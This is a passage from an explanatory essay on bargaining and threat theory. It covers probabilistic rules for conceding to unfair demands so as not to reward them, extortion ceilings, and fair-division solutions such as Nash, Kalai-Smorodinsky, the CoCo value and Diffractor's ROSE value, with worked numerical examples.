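Moderate penalties cost little here. Raising the penalty from zero to 10 cents loses another 22 cents in total, and it removes the incentive to overclaim unless more than about one person in eleven is a pushover. But the loss grows faster as the rate rises, and at 80 cents Ann gets nothing. The loss also grows with the size of the disagreement. If Ann and Ben each thought they should get $6, a rate of 50 cents would leave them with $2 each and waste $6.

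Once Ann and Ben have agreed on $3 and $4, both would gain from sharing the wasted $3. However, if Ben expects them to share it, the penalty may no longer deter him. Economists have studied related procedures as meta-bargaining, in which the two sides want to apply different bargaining solutions. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) analyses a procedure that improves the disagreement point in repeated stages, so that it approaches the Pareto frontier.

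Suppose Ann and Ben start from Armstrong's $4 and $5 and apply the same method to the remaining dollar. Ann would split it equally, and Ben would take 60 cents. Ann therefore gets another 40 cents and Ben another 50, leaving 10 cents to divide in the same way. Repeating this leaves Ann with about $4.44 and Ben with about $5.56. No money is lost, but Ben gets about 56 cents more than an equal share because he claimed more than half.

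Other mechanisms give the two sides a reason to converge. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* considers two of them, proposed by van Damme and Chun, for which only one bargaining solution is an equilibrium choice in every game. It also describes undesirable properties of both.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving the leftover money to a third person. Under Armstrong's variant, Charlie would get the dollar that Ann and Ben couldn't agree on. This avoids waste without giving Ben any more, unless Charlie secretly pays him 50 cents for having caused the disagreement. The commenter recognised the risk of bribes and noted that the idea also fails if everyone has to be part of the deal, because then no outsider is left to take the surplus.

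If failing to agree would be a disaster, even a wasteful agreement can be worth a great deal. Suppose each driver in the earlier game of Chicken thinks it fair that the other swerves. Under Armstrong's variant, each gets −1 instead of the −100 of a crash, for instance because both swerve and each also gives up 1. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that Yudkowsky didn't prove that each side would want to take part in such a procedure.

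*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proves something close to this for agents that choose their programs independently and can read each other's code. Each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least up to the point where everyone gets the payoff of their own least favourite outcome on the Pareto frontier. In Chicken, that is −1 each. The main assumption is that an agent doesn't expect others to bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni writes in the later *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that one of the algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The result is much less useful to Ann and Ben. It guarantees them nothing, because the least favourite outcome for each of them on their frontier is getting none of the $10.

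### The opponent's other opportunities

These calculations all assume that the opponent gets nothing beyond its payoff from the deal. Yudkowsky warns that the target must also count the opponent's costs and other opportunities. In his example, offering a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter the buyer if another seller makes the same offer.

Suppose a buyer wants 1,000 boxes, each worth $12 to him, and the fair price is $10. A fair deal gives him a surplus of $2,000. He insists on paying $9, so the seller offers him only 500 boxes at that price. His surplus is then 500 × $3 = $1,500, which is $500 less than in the fair deal. But if a second seller follows the same policy, he can buy 500 boxes from each and end up with a surplus of $3,000. For the demand to leave him worse off than the fair deal, the sellers together must sell him no more than 666 boxes at $9.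 A seller who doesn't know how many other sellers the buyer can visit may have to refuse the price altogether.

The same problem arises if a smaller deal frees the opponent to gain something elsewhere. In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the target could accept (10, 11) because the opponent's 11 is less than the 12 it would have got at the fair point. But if settling for less saves the opponent effort that it can use to gain 2 elsewhere, its total is 13, and the target has rewarded the demand.

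With threats, the opponent's other opportunities are often other victims. Bob could pay Alice $299 without rewarding her threat because her button had cost her $300. But if the button also works on nine other people and they all reason as Bob does, she collects $2,990. To avoid rewarding her, the ten of them must pay less than $300 in total, or under $30 each, and Bob can work that out only if he knows about the other nine.

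## How often should an unfair demand be accepted?

Ann and Ben could settle on $3 and $4 because each was willing to consider smaller deals. A threatener who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand doesn't allow this. In the ultimatum game, a responder offered $4 would accept if the proposer burned slightly more than $1 of his $6, but she has no way to ask for that. She can get a similar effect by refusing such offers at random, slightly more than one time in six. A proposer who tries to keep $6 then averages a little under $5, so he would do better to propose an equal split.

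Yudkowsky described this rule in *planecrash*, an online novel in which children learn it by dividing 12 sweets. A child offered 5 sweets accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the other child gets, on average, slightly fewer than the 6 sweets an equal split would give. The novel stresses that this isn't retaliation, since the unfair offer may be an honest mistake. Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats in general in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), a post also available as a paper. The rule applies the principle from Yudkowsky's 2013 post to the opponent's average payoff.

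### The ceiling

Suppose the threatener gets T if the target concedes, R if the target refuses, and F from bargaining fairly. (All three are now the threatener's utilities, unlike the letters in Ellsberg's formula.) If the concession probability is p, the threatener can expect pT + (1 − p)R from making the demand. The demand is a mistake if this is less than F, which means that

p < (F − R) / (T − R)

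The right-hand side is the ceiling on the concession probability. It doesn't depend on the zero or unit of the threatener's utility scale, or on the target's utilities. One minus the ceiling is (T − F)/(T − R), which is Ellsberg's critical risk, calculated for the threatener. It is the chance of refusal at which pressing the demand is no better for the threatener than settling for the fair deal.

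The target must keep its probability of conceding strictly below the ceiling, because at the ceiling the threatener loses nothing by trying. According to Samin, a reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post almost found the rule but left out this small reduction. The formula also requires F to be greater than R. If R is greater, the threatener gains even when the target refuses, as a bank does when it repossesses a valuable house, and no probability of conceding will deter the threatener.

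Researchers who study the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma use the same expression. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, and its generous version sometimes forgives a defection. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) gives Molander's limit on how often to forgive, which is the smaller of two fractions. The first is the ceiling above, with F as the payoff from mutual cooperation and R as the payoff from mutual defection. Keeping to it deters an opponent who always defects, and keeping to the second deters one who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. With the payoffs of Yudkowsky's Prisoner's Dilemma, both fractions are 1/3.

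The same paper describes a computer experiment in which 99 random strategies competed with one that was almost tit-for-tat. That strategy spread first, but a more generous version eventually drove out all the others. Strict tit-for-tat is at a disadvantage because a single mistake can set off a long series of retaliations.

The formula gives the concession probabilities that would deter a threatener who predicts the target's policy and adapts to it, but it does not show that threateners will adapt. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Ultimatum Game*, which contains an earlier version of the rule, says nobody had derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice. In 2024, a reader asked Samin for such a derivation, and another reader recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem.

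### Dividing ten dollars by chance

The table applies the rule to the $10 ultimatum game, where F is $5 and R is zero. The payoffs are for a responder who accepts at the ceiling, so actual payoffs are very slightly lower. The last column shows how often people accepted such offers in an experiment Arbital cites.

| Offer | Ceiling | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost | People accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
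| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 | 79% |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 | 45% |
| $2 | 5/8 (63%) | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 | 27% |
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 | 20% |

The responder bears the whole loss, since the proposer expects about $5 whatever he offers, but she still does better than if she refused every unfair offer and got nothing. Arbital suggests raising the ceiling to the power of 1.01 to make greedier offers slightly worse for the proposer. He then expects about 1 cent less than $5 if he offers $4, and about 3 cents less if he offers $1.

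One of Samin's readers thought of a simpler rule, which is to accept with a probability equal to the share on offer. This also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but it wastes far more. The responder accepts an offer of $4 only 40 percent of the time, so on average she gets $1.60 and the proposer gets $2.40. She even rejects half of all fair offers. The reader acknowledged that the rule does not obviously extend to other kinds of threat.

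A responder who can announce a rule might try to get more than half. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using the randomised rule in real life, suggested that she accept with a probability equal to the square of the share she is offered. The proposer's best reply is to offer $6.67, which she accepts only four times in nine, so she averages $2.96. She could instead refuse everything below $9, and a proposer who gave in would pay it. But the proposer can use the randomised rule too. Arbital says he should offer such a responder $9 at most 55 percent of the time, so that she averages less than $5.

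People in the experiment accepted $4 offers about as often as the rule recommends, but they accepted lower offers far less often than it recommends. A $3 offer earned the proposer only $3.15 on average. People who scored highly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose obvious answers are wrong, were more lenient and accepted 92 percent of $4 offers. That rate is above the ceiling, and a proposer facing only these people would average $5.52 by offering $4.

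Arbital suggests that harshness may make sense if some other responders are too soft, like the pushovers Ben might meet. A proposer who offers $3 averages $4.90 from responders who accept 70 percent of the time. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts 90 percent of the time instead, and he can't tell which ones, he averages more than $5 by offering $3 to everyone. This explanation fits the figures, but so would anger at low offers. A better clue is that people accept $2 far more often when they know that the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more, so a refusal has nothing to deter.

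### Chicken with a coin toss

In the game of Chicken, Samin takes 2 as the fair payoff. Two drivers can reach it by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, because the average of 5 and −1 is 2. A driver who insists on going straight gets 5 if the target swerves and −100 if it doesn't. The ceiling on how often the target should swerve is therefore (2 + 100)/(5 + 100) = 102/105, or about 97 percent.

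Against an opponent who has already committed to going straight, a target that swerves at this ceiling rate has an expected utility of 102/105 × (−1) + 3/105 × (−100), or about −3.8. Always swerving would get −1, so the target gives up about 2.8 in each such encounter to leave opponents no reason to commit in the first place. Never swerving serves the same purpose but gets −100, which gives up 99.

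The ceiling is this high because a crash hurts the opponent as much as the target. Suppose instead that the opponent drives a lorry and would lose less in a crash, while the target would still lose 100.

| Opponent's utility from a crash | Ceiling | Target's expected utility if the opponent has committed |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 97% | −3.8 |
| −20 | 88% | −12.9 |
| −5 | 70% | −30.7 |
| 0 | 40% | −60.4 |

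As the threat becomes cheaper to carry out, each refusal hurts the opponent less, so the target has to refuse more often.

### Extortion and the cost of the threat

In pure extortion, the two sides have no joint gain to divide, and F is what the threatener gets by making no threat. Suppose F is 0, and the threatener gains 5 if the target pays and loses 1 by carrying out the threat. The ceiling is then (0 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 1/6. If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, the ceiling is zero, because any chance of payment makes threats worthwhile.

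*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* compares two versions of Alice's button. She demands $1,000 from Bob in both, but pressing the button costs her $500 in one and $5,000 in the other. The essay argues that extortion works well only under three conditions, one of which is that the threatener could gain more than it could lose. The ceiling on how often Bob accepts is the threatener's cost divided by the cost plus the gain, which is 1/3 for the cheap button and 5/6 for the expensive one. If Alice makes the threat anyway, Bob loses $7,000 on average with the cheap button and $2,500 with the expensive one, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses. The rule therefore helps Bob least against the threats that are most tempting to make.

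Alice could also ask for less. If she demands $100 and pressing the button costs her $500, the ceiling is 5/6. Bob can pay just under 5/6 of the time, and she still does slightly worse on average than if she had left him alone.

The ceiling also rises if making the threat costs Alice money. If she spent $300 building the $500 button for this purpose, the ceiling on the $1,000 demand rises from 1/3 to 800/1,500, or about 53 percent. If she asks for only $299, the formula gives a number above 1, so Bob can safely pay every time, as in the earlier example. Laws against extortion have a similar effect, because a threatener who expects a fine has to subtract it from the proceeds.

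All these figures assume that Alice presses the button whenever Bob refuses. If she pressed it only half the time, a refusal would cost her $250 on average, and the ceiling on the $1,000 demand would fall from 1/3 to 1/5. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, model a threatener who can't make any commitment, and find that a threat that is costly to carry out can't extract money. This is the limiting case, in which the threatener always backs down, so the ceiling is zero and the target loses nothing by refusing.

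### Unknown payoffs and mixed threateners

The ceiling depends on how much the threatener values each outcome. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about these values not to give in at all. A target with some information can concede with a probability low enough that it is certain not to encourage the threat. The ceiling rises with the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat and falls with its gain from success, so the target needs only a minimum for the loss and a maximum for the gain. In the lorry example, a target who knows that the opponent would lose at least 5 in a crash can swerve almost 70 percent of the time.

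The threatener has an incentive to mislead the target about these payoffs. If pressing the button costs Alice $500 and she convinces Bob that it costs $5,000, he pays five times out of six, and she makes $750 on average from each threat. But she also needs Bob to believe the threat, and one that would cost her $5,000 looks more like a bluff. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art, outside the scope of logic, because payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. A target deciding whether to resist has to rely on the same kind of estimates.

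Bob may also face threateners he can't tell apart, some with the cheap button and some with the expensive one. If he pays slightly less than a third of the time, he deters both types. If he pays almost five sixths of the time, he deters only those with the expensive button, and everyone with the cheap one will threaten him. The higher rate has an advantage only when someone makes the threat regardless of his policy. If 1 percent of potential threateners do so, the lower rate is better for Bob unless fewer than about 2 percent have the cheap button.

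The best concession probability may be well below the ceiling. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* considers a group of players who use tit-for-tat with some forgiveness and meet one player who always defects. It distinguishes the most forgiving strategy that still keeps up with the defector from the strategy that gives the group the largest lead. When the players' different games don't affect one another, the group gets the largest lead by not forgiving at all. The size of the lead matters if the defector's strategy spreads whenever it earns more. A target who cares only about its own payoff should stay closer to the ceiling, but far enough below it to allow for mistakes about the threatener.

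### When the threatener can make another offer

The rule assumes that a refusal ends the negotiation. Suppose instead that the proposer can make a better offer after each refusal and the responder applies the rule to each offer separately. He asks to keep $9, then $8, and so on down to $5, which she always accepts. They are sure to reach a deal, but he averages $8.33 and she averages $1.67.

A reader of Samin's post noticed this problem and suggested that, after one refusal, the responder should reject any further offer that is less than fair. A reply pointed out that this isn't enough. The proposer can ask for $9, which she accepts about half the time, and offer $5 if she refuses, so he averages about $7. The formula gives the right answer if R includes what the proposer gets later. If a refusal leads to an equal split, he gets $5, so R equals F and the ceiling is zero.

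The reply recommended always rejecting the first offer from someone who might make another, explaining the rule, and making clear that the next offer will be the last. Another possibility is to haggle until the other side won't improve its offer, and only then decide at random whether to accept.

Neither method deals well with people who have a good reason to come back with a new offer. For example, a buyer might raise an offer after finding that another seller's goods are worse than expected. If the seller refuses to reopen the negotiation, both miss out on a good deal, but if the seller is known to reopen negotiations, buyers can start low and invent a reason later. The reader who raised this objection didn't know of a strategy that allows for new information without being exploitable.

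### Honest dice

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule in a pay review. The writer, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, gave the boss the probability of staying after each possible outcome: 100 percent after the highest rating, 90 percent after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one, and 50 percent if the company started a performance improvement plan. The rating was average and a ten-sided die came up 6, so the writer stayed.

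Whether a 10 percent chance that the writer will leave is enough to deter the company depends on the money at stake. If replacing the writer would cost $50,000, the risk costs the company $5,000 on average. That is enough to deter it from withholding a deserved raise of $3,000, but not one of $8,000.

The boss didn't see the die roll. The writer had offered to prove the result was honest by choosing a seed for a random number generator and sharing its hash, a value that is easy to compute from the seed but practically impossible to reverse. The boss could check the seed against the hash afterwards. A careful boss would also add a number of their own after receiving the hash, because otherwise the writer could try seeds until one gave a convenient result. The company didn't think any of this was necessary.

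A target can prove that its roll was honest and still not act on the result. In Chicken, a target whose die comes up "go straight" would still rather swerve than crash. If opponents think the target will ignore half of its "go straight" results, they can expect 3.5 from committing, compared with 2 from the coin toss.

A suggestion in the discussion of Samin's post was to publish statistics about how the target acted in similar situations. This could work for offers of $4, because a responder who follows the rule has less than a 3 percent chance of accepting 20 in a row. In Chicken, refusals are so rare that a target who follows the rule has about one chance in 18 of never refusing in 100 encounters. Observers would need a very long record to distinguish this target from one who always swerves.

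A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* doubted that announcing probabilities would bring better offers than announcing a fixed minimum. That doubt is justified if the opponent reasons well, but the purpose of randomising is to lose less when a low offer comes anyway. The reader also worried that over-optimistic people would make low offers and hope for a lucky roll, which is a reason to keep the probability of accepting further below the ceiling. Another reader warned that in most workplaces, someone who negotiated this way would get a reputation for playing nasty games and lose colleagues' trust.

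### Risk and catastrophe

The ceiling can be calculated in dollars only if the threatener is indifferent to risk. If the proposer's utility is the square root of the money he gets, the ceiling for a $4 offer is √5/√6, or 91 percent instead of 83 percent, because he dislikes the gamble. If he enjoys gambling and his utility is the square of the money, the ceiling is 25/36, or 69 percent, and a responder who accepts 83 percent of the time would encourage him to offer $4. The target's attitude to risk affects whether the rule is attractive, but not the ceiling. Someone whom a single refusal could ruin may prefer to pay every time and put up with more threats.

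The rule is hardest to accept when the conflict would be catastrophic. If a crash in Chicken were a hundred times worse for both drivers, the ceiling would be 10,002/10,005, and the target would go straight about once in 3,300 encounters. Its expected utility against a committed opponent would fall only from −3.8 to −4.0, because crashes would also be rarer. But if the crash were a hundred times worse only for the target, the ceiling would stay at 97 percent, and the target's expected utility would fall to about −287.

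Even when the average loss is small, the target has to be prepared to cause a disaster on the result of a random draw. One of Samin's readers asked how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives. A reply recommended being unpredictable without randomising, and compared this to nuclear deterrence. Another commenter thought that China might not have enough missiles to be sure of striking back after an attack, but that it builds extra silos as decoys, so an attacker can't be sure of destroying them all. Others thought that nuclear powers should be completely open about retaliating for a nuclear strike, and that it may be best never to give in to certain kinds of threat.

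Being unpredictable can't fully replace the rule, because opponents will keep making demands if they expect the target to give way once they have committed.

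## What is a fair share, and can a threat change it?

Every rule for conceding part of a demand starts from a fair split. For example, the limit on how often to give in depends on what the threatener would have got from bargaining fairly. An even split of the $10 looked fair for Ann and Ben because they could compare their gains in dollars and neither could hurt the other. If either condition is missing, theories of bargaining give different answers about what is fair.

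### Nash's solution and a rival

The best-known answer, from Nash, is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. If they are dividing $10 and would otherwise get nothing, this is an equal split, because 5 × 5 is 25, while 6 × 4 is 24.

The rule also works without money. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can only barter, and in the best deal Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. On the scales Nash chose, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If we multiply all of Jack's utilities by ten, every product also grows tenfold, so the same deal still has the largest product.

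Nash derived the rule from four conditions. No other deal may be better for both sides, the choice must not depend on the scale used to measure either side's utility, and both sides must gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. Removing deals that the two sides would not have chosen must also leave the choice unchanged.

The proof starts by choosing the scales so that the deal with the largest product is at the point (1, 1), where each side gains 1. No available deal can then have gains totaling more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and (1, 1) could achieve a product above 1. All the deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one edge along the line where the gains total 2. If every point in the square were available, the outcome would have to be (1, 1) by the symmetry and efficiency conditions. Under the last condition, removing the unavailable points can't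 change that outcome.

That last condition is the disputed one, because a deal that nobody ends up choosing may still strengthen one side's bargaining position. Suppose a rule stops Ben from keeping more than $6 of the $10. Nash's solution is still $5 each, because the rule removes only deals that were not going to be chosen. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Ann could hope for $10 and Ben for $6, so each gets 62.5 percent of that, or $6.25 for Ann and $3.75 for Ben.

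Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution also avoids an odd feature of Nash's. Suppose Ann and Ben must agree on a plan, and get 0 each if they don't. One plan gives Ann 100 and Ben 0, another gives Ann 0 and Ben 100, and a third gives them 75 each. They can also draw lots between plans. Both solutions choose the third plan. Then someone thinks of a fourth, which gives Ann 100 and Ben 70. Whatever Ann gets, the most Ben can get is now at least as high as before. But Nash's solution switches to the new plan, so Ben drops from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution raises both to about 76.9.

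### Threats that move the disagreement point

Both solutions take the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), the two sides determine it through their threats. Each side first commits to a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail. The sides then bargain from the resulting disagreement point according to Nash's earlier solution. Each side chooses its threat by considering how it will affect the bargaining.

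If the sides can pay each other and utility is linear in money, it is easy to see which threats work. Let M be the largest total the two can produce together, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs if both carry out their threats. They share the improvement equally, so side 1 gets

d₁ + ½(M − d₁ − d₂) = ½M + ½(d₁ − d₂)

Side 1 therefore wants a threat that makes the difference d₁ − d₂ as large as possible, and side 2 wants one that makes it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and every finite zero-sum game has a definite value. Each side gets half the largest joint payoff, plus half that value for side 1 or minus half that value for side 2. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They show that the solutions of Nash, Raiffa and Selten, among others, agree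 with it when the sides can pay each other.

In their example, two hot-dog sellers can each go to an airport with 40 customers or a beach with 100. If they go to the same place, they split the customers equally. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. Their combined earnings are highest when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, which brings in $40 + $200 = $240, or $120 each if split equally. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach, where the first makes $50 and the second makes $100. Half of that $50 difference is $25, so the first seller's value is $120 − $25 = $95 and the second's is $120 + $25 = $145. To reach these values, the second seller pays the first $55 to go to the airport.

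This seems reasonable, partly because the threats are mild. Each seller would go to the beach anyway without a deal. The result is different when one side can do serious damage. Suppose a threatener and a target can make $10 by working together. They split it equally until the threatener acquires a weapon that destroys $100 of the target's property and costs $1 to use. If the threatener uses it, the difference between their payoffs is −1 − (−100) = 99. Half of that difference shifts from the target to the threatener, so the threatener gets 5 + 49.5 = $54.50 and the target gets 5 − 49.5 = −$44.50.

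| Weapons | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $5 |
| Threatener can destroy $100 at a cost of $1 | −$44.50 | $54.50 |
| Threatener can destroy $1,000 at a cost of $1 | −$494.50 | $504.50 |
| Each can destroy $100 at a cost of $1 | $5 | $5 |

In the second row, the target gives up its share of the $10 and pays another $44.50 of its own money. Every extra dollar of damage the weapon could do earns the threatener 50 cents, although nobody uses it. The threatener would pay up to $49.50 to build the weapon, and the target would pay as much for one of its own. If both build one, each gets $5 again, minus what it spent on its weapon.

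Whether the threatener could get $54.50 depends on its ability to commit to using the weapon. Once talks have failed, using it costs a dollar and brings in nothing, so it counts as a threat under the incentive test. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides meet repeatedly and can sign contracts than in Nash's one-off setting. If both sides can commit, the CoCo value plausibly predicts what they will agree on. But it is a poor fair point for a target whose policy is known in advance, because it gives anyone who can build a weapon a reason to do so.

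### Giving up a condition

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, so anyone who rejects the value must reject at least one condition. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author Diffractor rejects the condition that having more options never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves and the driver gets 5. If the driver has a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask for a coin toss, which is worth only 2 to the driver. Similarly, a target might give up a lot to someone who couldn't otherwise avoid doing harm, and still owe nothing to someone who could simply choose not to do it.

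Diffractor's first remedy was to keep splitting the gains equally, but to measure them from a fallback that both sides would stick to. Such a fallback is called a correlated equilibrium, a plan that neither side could gain by departing from alone. The plan may use a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. Using the weapon costs $1, so it can't be part of such a plan, and the $10 is again split equally.

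Many games have several such plans. In Chicken, "A swerves" and "B swerves" both qualify, and the drivers disagree about which one to start from. The remedy is also very sensitive to small changes in preferences. If the threatener got one cent's worth of pleasure from using the weapon, instead of losing a dollar, the fallback would include using it, and the threatener's share would rise from $5 to about $55. A reader of the post pointed out that agents would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, as Alice did when she altered herself to enjoy pressing the button.

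### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. For games with payments, it meets the following conditions:

- The two sides waste no money.
- A gift of $100 to one side before the game makes that side exactly $100 better off at the end.
- Small changes in payoffs lead to small changes in the result.
- Adding an option that merely duplicates a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
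- Each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself without a deal.
- Buttons that only destroy the other side's utility change nothing.

The ROSE value is an average over two "initiative games", which differ in who moves first. Suppose side 1 has the initiative. It commits to an action, or to a lottery over actions, and assumes that side 2 will reply with whatever is best for side 2. It then pays side 2 just enough to choose the reply that maximises their total instead. The most that side 1 can extract in this way is

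E₁ = max over side 1's actions of [max(U₁ + U₂) − max U₂]

where both maxima inside the brackets are over side 2's replies. Side 2 now makes an offer of its own. It guarantees side 1 the amount E₁ if they both play whatever produces the largest total in the whole game, and it keeps the remainder, M − E₁. In the other initiative game, side 2 gets E₂ and side 1 gets M − E₂. Averaging the two gives side 1

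½M + ½(E₁ − E₂)

This looks like the CoCo value, except that the second term compares what each side can extract instead of how far each can get ahead of the other.

A destructive button has no effect. Suppose side 1 can destroy an amount D of side 2's utility, however large, without reducing its own, alongside any other action. M stays the same because pressing the button only lowers the total. If side 1 has the initiative and commits to pressing it, U₂ and U₁ + U₂ both fall by D whatever side 2 replies. Both maxima in the formula for E₁ therefore fall by D, and their difference doesn't change. If side 2 has the initiative, E₂ doesn't change either, because side 1's own utility is the same with or without the button, and the reply that maximises the total doesn't include pressing it.

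In the $10 example, suppose the joint project pays $5 directly to each side if both take part. E₁ and E₂ are then both $5, so the ROSE value is $5 each. The $100 weapon makes no difference, because committing to use it would only lower the threatener's E by the dollar it costs. If using it were instead worth one cent to the threatener, their share would rise to $5.01, not to $55.

In the simplest case, only one side has a choice and the other can only pay. Suppose Alice runs a workshop next to Bob's house. If she works loudly, she gets $41 and Bob gets $10. If she works quietly, she gets $30 and Bob gets $50. The formula then gives Alice the most she could have had without any payment, $41, and gives Bob the rest of the largest total, $80 − $41 = $39. So Bob pays her $11 to work quietly, plus perhaps a cent so that she gains by agreeing.

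The CoCo value would be 55.5 for Alice and 24.5 for Bob. If Alice could also burn down Bob's house, leaving her with 0 and him with −1,000, the CoCo value would become 540 for her and −460 for him. The ROSE value would still be 41 for her and 39 for him.

Diffractor proved that if extra options never hurt the side that has the choice, the ROSE value is the only acceptable result in this one-sided case.

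1. Suppose Alice can work quietly or choose a special option that gives her exactly 41 and Bob exactly 39. She can guarantee herself 41, Bob can guarantee himself 39 by paying nothing, and the total is 80, so they must get 41 and 39.
2. Give Alice buttons that destroy her own or Bob's utility. By assumption, this changes nothing.
3. Let her work loudly as well. This adds nothing new, because she could already get the same result by choosing the special option and destroying 29 of Bob's utility.
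4. Take away the special option and the buttons. Losing options can't raise Alice's payoff above 41, and working loudly still guarantees her 41. She therefore gets 41, and Bob gets the other 39.

When both sides have choices to make, a similar proof needs much less obvious conditions, and Diffractor was not entirely satisfied with it.

### Where the ROSE value runs into trouble

The proof about destructive buttons relies on the damage being the same whatever the target does. The damage from a conditional threat depends on the target's choice, and such a threat can still pay. Suppose the target decides how to divide $10 and can choose $5 each, $9 for the threatener and $1 for itself, or no deal. The threatener can set the $100 weapon to go off unless it gets the $9. If the threatener has the initiative, the target does best by giving in, and the threatener gets $9. If the target has the initiative,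 it chooses $5 each, since using the weapon would only cost the threatener money. The average of the two cases is $7 for the threatener and $3 for the target.

The threat earns the threatener $2, far less than under the CoCo value, and a weapon that did $100,000 of damage would earn no more. But $2 is still a reason to make the threat. If both sides could make such threats, the result would be close to tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. Conditional threats are difficult to rule out because they are hard to tell apart from conditional rewards, which bargaining requires.

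The ROSE value can also leave sellers with little or nothing. One of Diffractor's readers described a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away is worth nothing to him, so the ROSE value gives him nothing for the loaf, or one cent if we add a cent to make him hand it over. If the ingredients cost $1, he loses 99 cents even with the added cent. If he phoned the customer before baking, when he could still save the dollar, she would agree to pay $1.01, leaving him a profit of one cent.

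By contrast, if the loaf is worth $5 to her, the CoCo value sets the price at $2.50. The ROSE value would also be $2.50 if we described the game so that the two have to agree on a price before the loaf changes hands. The baker could then refuse to hand over the loaf unless she pays, a conditional threat he has no way to make in the first version. Most people would say that a baker is entitled to make that threat, but the formula includes entitlements only through the list of available moves.

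When the sides can't pay each other, Diffractor invents an exchange rate between their utilities. The rate is based on how much one side gains when the other gives up a little at a particular point on the Pareto frontier. That point is a ROSE point if the ROSE value, calculated with payments at that rate, leads back to the same point. There may be more than one ROSE point.

In the earlier example with the first three plans, Ann and Ben could have (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75). Between the last two, Ann gains 3 for every 1 that Ben gives up, so we count each unit of Ben's utility as 3 of Ann's. The largest total is then 300. Ann takes 100 and leaves Ben 200 when she has the initiative, and Ben takes all 300 when he has it. On average, Ann gets 50 and Ben gets 250, which is 83.3 in his own units. The point (50, 83.3) is on the frontier between those two plans, so it is a ROSE point. By the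 same reasoning, so are (83.3, 50) and (75, 75).

Ann and Ben therefore still have something to bargain about. Diffractor suggested another round of bargaining over which ROSE point to use, with the worst of them as the new disagreement point, and expected repeated rounds to quickly make the remaining dispute very small. He had not proved this, or that every game without payments has a ROSE point.

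One attractive property of ROSE points is that they depend on the disagreement point only as far as it limits what each side can demand. Suppose that failing to agree on one of the three plans would now leave Ben with -1,000, while Ann would still get 0. Nash's solution moves from 75 each to 100 for Ann and nothing for Ben. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives Ann about 93 and Ben about 21. The three ROSE points don't change, because neither side's best outcome has changed. Ray and Vohra (2024) make a related distinction for larger groups. In their solution, a threat by some members to break away restricts which bargains are possible, but it isn't subtracted from anyone's payoff as the disagreement point is.

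### No neutral scale

Equal gains in utility can't define a fair share, because each side's utility scale is arbitrary. Any division in which both sides gain something is an equal split on some pair of scales. For example, if Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, multiplying Jack's utilities by 2.4 makes their gains equal.

Each solution in effect uses its own scale. Kalai and Smorodinsky's is an equal split if we set each side's disagreement payoff at 0 and the most it could hope for at 100. Nash's is an equal split if we scale the payoffs so that, for a small move along the frontier from the chosen deal, one side's gain equals the other's loss. The CoCo value measures everything in dollars. None of these scales measures how much the outcome matters to each person.

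*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) studies "egalitarian" solutions, which give everyone equal gains in utility. These solutions require comparing people's utilities, but even an agreed comparison wouldn't settle what is fair. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10, and everyone accepts that a dollar is worth three times as much to Ben because he is hungry. To equalise their gains in utility, we would give Ann $7.50 and Ben $2.50. To maximise their total utility, we would give Ben the whole $10. Nash's solution doesn't use the comparison and gives them $5 each.

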